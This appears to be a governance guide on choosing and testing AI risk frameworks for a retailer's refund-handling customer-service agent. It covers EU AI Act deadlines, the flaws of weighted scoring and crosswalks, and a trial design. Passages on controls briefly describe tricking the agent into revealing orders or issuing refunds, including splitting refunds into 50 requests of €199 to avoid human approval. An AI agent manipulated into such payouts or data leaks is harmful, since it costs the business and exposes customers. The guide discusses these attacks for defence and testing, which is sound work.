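3. **Record the same eight facts about each framework that remains.** The table below lists them.
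4. **Grade the evidence.** Independent validation, adoption evidence and predictive value each get one of three grades: tested, indirect or absent.
5. **Choose one main framework, try it out, and set a date for dropping it.**

| Fact to record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Authorship and funding | Who wrote it, who paid, and what they sell |
| Derivation | Whether the contents came from incidents, experiments, expert opinion or other frameworks |
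| Recognisable breach | Whether two outsiders would agree that a firm had broken it |
| Independent validation | Tests by people who gain nothing from the result |
| Adoption evidence | Signs that users changed what they do, beyond naming the framework |
| Predictive value | Whether assessors agree, whether later harms were on the list, and whether flagged systems fail more often |
| Revision history | Dates of each version and reasons for the changes |
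| Cost | Fees, staff time and yearly upkeep |

"Tested" means somebody has measured the thing in question for this framework, with a test that could have produced a bad result. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from a similar framework, another industry or a simulation. "Absent" means the firm searched and found no evidence. A framework can be tested and do badly, so the firm should write the result and who ran the test beside the grade. Most AI frameworks will have at least one "absent" grade, which doesn't mean they have failed.

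Anyone can check whether an outsider could recognise a breach of a framework by reading its text, though this test is easy to overlook. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC, lists 102 actions suggested under the "govern" function of NIST's AI RMF, about 40 of which begin with the words "Establish policies". An outsider can check that a policy exists, but one of these policies is for allocating "appropriate resources" to assessing AI's impact on society, and no outsider could say when a firm had fallen short of that. The list also helps in estimating how much work the framework requires. If each of 40 policies took five hours to write and agree, a firm would spend 200 hours before changing anything about its AI.

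### A worked example

Take a retailer with 400 staff that sells online in the EU and California. It has bought an AI agent that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The retailer is considering the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, OWASP's list for applications that run on language models, and AIUC-1.

**Legal duties.** California's SB 53 doesn't apply, because the retailer doesn't train frontier models. Privacy law applies, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and probably the California Consumer Privacy Act. The EU's AI Act also applies, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have moved many of its deadlines. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The table combines dates from Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and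 *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems new to the market since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marks, for older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| New prohibited uses | 2 December 2026 |
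| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

As of 5 December 2026, the first four rules in the table are in force, the third and fourth since 2 December. A retailer that has heard only that the EU "delayed the AI Act" could therefore already be breaking it. The duties to inform customers and mark content fall mainly on the agent's provider, here the supplier, and the retailer should get written confirmation that the supplier has met them. If the retailer had commissioned the agent and run it under its own name, it might count as the provider.

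An agent that handles orders and refunds probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides which customers can buy on credit probably is. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* covers the draft guidelines the European Commission has issued on which systems count as high-risk. None of the four frameworks can replace these legal duties.

**Contracts.** The retailer should ask its sales staff what customers require before it chooses a framework. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a firm that is partway through ISO/IEC 42001 certification for one product's AI features when it learns that a large customer wants a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, because the AI draws on shared data. The firm then has to widen the project or start again. This retailer sells to the public, and nobody has asked it for a certificate.

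Checking for fit rules out frontier safety frameworks and risk taxonomies that only name dangers. The other four remain, but each would have a different user. Managers would use the AI RMF to decide who is responsible for the agent. Engineers would use the OWASP list when connecting the agent to the order system. ISO/IEC 42001 would cover how the whole company manages AI. The supplier would get an AIUC-1 certificate, and the retailer would ask to see it.

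| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | OWASP list | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | US government agency | International standards bodies | Nonprofit | Start-up that sells certificates and insurance |
| Derivation | Public consultation | Agreement among national committees | Expert survey and incident records | Existing frameworks and law |
| Could an outsider recognise a breach? | Seldom | Yes, in company procedures | Yes, by attacking the agent | Yes, by attacking the agent |
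| Independent validation | Absent | Indirect | Absent | Indirect |
| Adoption evidence | Indirect | Indirect | Absent | Absent |
| Predictive value | Absent | Absent | Tested, with a weak result | Absent |
| Published | January 2023 | December 2023 | Latest edition August 2026 | 2025 |
| Main cost | Staff time | Audits and staff time | Engineers' time | Audit and tests, which the supplier may pass on in its price |

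Only one of the twelve evidence grades is "tested". The OWASP list's leaders ran that test and found that the experts' ranking agreed only weakly with recorded incidents. The indirect evidence is mixed. Pollution audits in Gujarat and privacy seals on websites both give reason to doubt certificates whose holders choose and pay the checker, as with ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Firms with ISO 9001 certification were less likely to go out of business, a mildly encouraging sign for suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The only evidence on adopting the AI RMF comes from a simulation in which a language model played the staff.

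The retailer can't tell from this evidence which framework works best, but it can still make a reasonable choice from the other rows. Its most urgent worry is that somebody will trick the agent into revealing orders or paying out refunds. The OWASP list covers such attacks, costs little, and leads to controls that an engineer can test this week. Spending months on ISO/IEC 42001 first would be hard to justify when the retailer has one agent and no customer wants the certificate.

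The retailer should therefore make the OWASP list its main framework and borrow from two of the others. It should ask the supplier for an AIUC-1 certificate or equivalent test results, and check that the testers had connected the agent to a refund tool. It needs only a few outcomes from the AI RMF, such as naming who may switch the agent off and planning for the supplier's system to fail. A firm with 30 AI systems, or with a large business customer that insists on a certificate, should put ISO/IEC 42001 first instead.

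### The trouble with weighted totals

Many firms would turn such a comparison into scores, multiply each by a weight and add them up. Here are invented scores out of 10 for two of the frameworks.

| | OWASP list | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers attacks on the agent | 8 | 3 |
| Customers recognise it | 2 | 9 |
| Low cost | 7 | 4 |
| Total with weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent | 6.0 | 5.0 |
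| Total with weights of 40, 40 and 20 per cent | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The OWASP list wins by a full point with the first set of weights and loses with the second, although the only change is that a tenth of the weight moves from attacks to recognition. Few managers could explain why 50 per cent was a better choice than 40. A manager who already preferred ISO/IEC 42001 could easily find weights that favour it.

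A high total can also hide a fatal weakness. A well-known statement of principles might score 0 for attacks, 9 for recognition and 10 for cost. With the second set of weights, its total would be 5.6, the same as ISO/IEC 42001 and higher than the OWASP list, even though it would do nothing to stop an attacker.

The people who developed the selection tools are wary of total scores for similar reasons. The AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II Instrument* advises against reporting an overall score and sets no pass mark, because the importance of each domain depends on the user's needs. Alaga and colleagues also recommend against a single grade. They point out that a framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on everything else wouldn't deserve praise. Yet if an A is worth 5 and an F is worth 0, that framework would average 3.6, between a B and a C.

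One proposal for producing a single grade is to multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance together, after giving each its own weight. A framework that scores zero on one of them then gets zero overall, however high its other scores are. But the weights don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's total by the same amount.

Screening avoids much of the trouble. The retailer can first reject any framework that doesn't address attacks on the agent or that costs too much, then discuss the remaining differences openly. A strict cut-off may exclude a good framework that narrowly misses it, so the retailer should screen only for things it would insist on however good the framework was in other ways. Managers will still disagree about the rest, but they will be arguing about whether customers' recognition of a framework matters more than its cost, rather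 than about small differences in scores.

### One set of controls for several frameworks

A firm that needs more than one framework can keep a single set of controls and use a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, to see which requirements each control meets. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that much of the work is reusable, so a firm can start with the AI RMF and move on to ISO/IEC 42001 later.

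Suppose the retailer requires a member of staff to approve any refund above €200, and the system logs each approval. This rule matches the four frameworks much less completely than a simple crosswalk might suggest.

| Framework | Related requirement | What the refund rule leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Policies on who oversees AI systems in use | Oversight of everything except refunds |
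| ISO/IEC 42001 | A statement that justifies including or omitting each listed control | The statement itself |
| OWASP list | A person's approval before high-risk actions | Other risky actions, such as changing a delivery address |
| AIUC-1 | Limits on the money an agent can move, with a log and attack tests | The tests, and a limit on many small refunds |

An attacker who made 50 requests for €199 would get €9,950 without anybody's approval. The crosswalk would still show a match in every row.

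Partial matches can make a firm look far better prepared than it is. If a framework has 40 requirements and a crosswalk matches 32 of them to existing controls, the firm may report that it meets 80 per cent of the requirements. But if 12 of those matches are partial, it fully meets only 20, or half. Chaining crosswalks makes the problem worse. If 80 per cent of the matches from framework A to framework B are complete, and the same is true from B to C, only about 64 per cent may be complete from A to C.

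Matches between requirements also tend to work in only one direction. A firm that runs test attacks on its AI agent every month has probably met a general requirement to test its AI, but a firm with a general testing policy may never have run one. A useful crosswalk therefore marks each match as full or partial, gives its direction, and lists the work still needed to meet the other requirement.

Some authors would go further and merge the frameworks. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 frameworks for assessing AI risks. It observed that users struggle to choose between them and that their effectiveness is unclear, then outlined what a better framework should contain. Unless the old frameworks were withdrawn, a new one would leave users with 17 to choose from.

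The second outcome is more likely unless the existing publishers cooperate, because a new author can't withdraw other people's documents. Software that blends frameworks, such as the tool UMBC Training proposed, could add even more frameworks, because each user could end up with a different blend. Narayanan and Schoeberl also suggest that an organisation that finds an empty cell in their matrix could combine existing frameworks or create its own. Selection tools multiply too. According to *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II*, a 2013 review found 40 tools for appraising clinical guidelines.

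Before adopting a unified framework, a firm should check whether any publisher has agreed to retire an older document in its favour, as Australia's government did with its voluntary standard. If none has, the firm should treat the unified framework as one more candidate and compare it with the rest.

### A trial the firm can run

The retailer can learn something about the OWASP list from its own past. An organiser picks 24 changes that the firm has made to its chatbots and other automated systems, 12 that led to an incident or near miss and 12 that caused no trouble. For each change, the organiser describes the system as it was before anybody knew what would happen. Two assessors who don't know the outcomes then work separately, using the list to flag the changes they consider risky and explain why.

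The organiser compares the two assessors' answers with each other and with what the firm's own reviews flagged at the time. A flag on a change that turned out to be harmless counts as a false alarm, and any other flag counts only if the assessor gave the right reason. The results might look like this, where a change counts as flagged if either assessor flagged it.

| | The firm's reviews at the time | Assessors with the OWASP list |
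|---|---|---|
| Incidents caught, out of 12 | 5 | 9 |
| False alarms, out of 12 | 2 | 4 |

The list would have caught four more incidents but raised two more false alarms. That trade-off is worthwhile if looking into a flag takes an afternoon and an incident costs thousands of euros. Each flag would be slightly less informative, because the likelihood ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

With only 12 incidents, a list that caught 9 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 43 to 95 per cent. The assessors may also do better simply because people know more about attacks on AI now than they did when the incidents happened. The firm should use its own incidents where it can, because public ones from before August 2026 may have helped shape the list.

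If the two assessors often disagree, the organiser should find out why before blaming either one. The list may be vague, or one of them may not know the order system well. More assessors would help. The AGREE Next Steps Consortium recommends at least two, and preferably four, for a clinical guideline, while *Reliability and validity of the AGREE instrument used by physical therapists* puts the minimum at three. A mid-sized firm may be able to spare only two, with a third to look at the cases where they disagree.

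A firm with too few incidents can have a colleague plant ten known weaknesses in a test copy of the agent, such as a missing refund limit or access to every customer's address. The assessors then see how many they can find using the list. This shows whether the list helps people spot those weaknesses, but not how often they cause harm.

The retailer should then use the list on the live agent for six months. Before starting, managers should write down what would count as finding nothing. A sensible rule is to drop the list if it reveals no problem that existing checks missed and changes no decision about the agent. For each finding, staff should record the date, the list item that led to it, the hours it took and what they changed.

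The rule needs two exceptions. The firm can't drop anything that a law or contract requires, although it can stop doing more than the minimum. It also shouldn't drop a safeguard against a rare disaster just because nothing happened for six months, and should test the safeguard with a simulated attack instead. Someone who didn't choose the framework should make the decision in June, because the person who chose it has a reason to find it useful.
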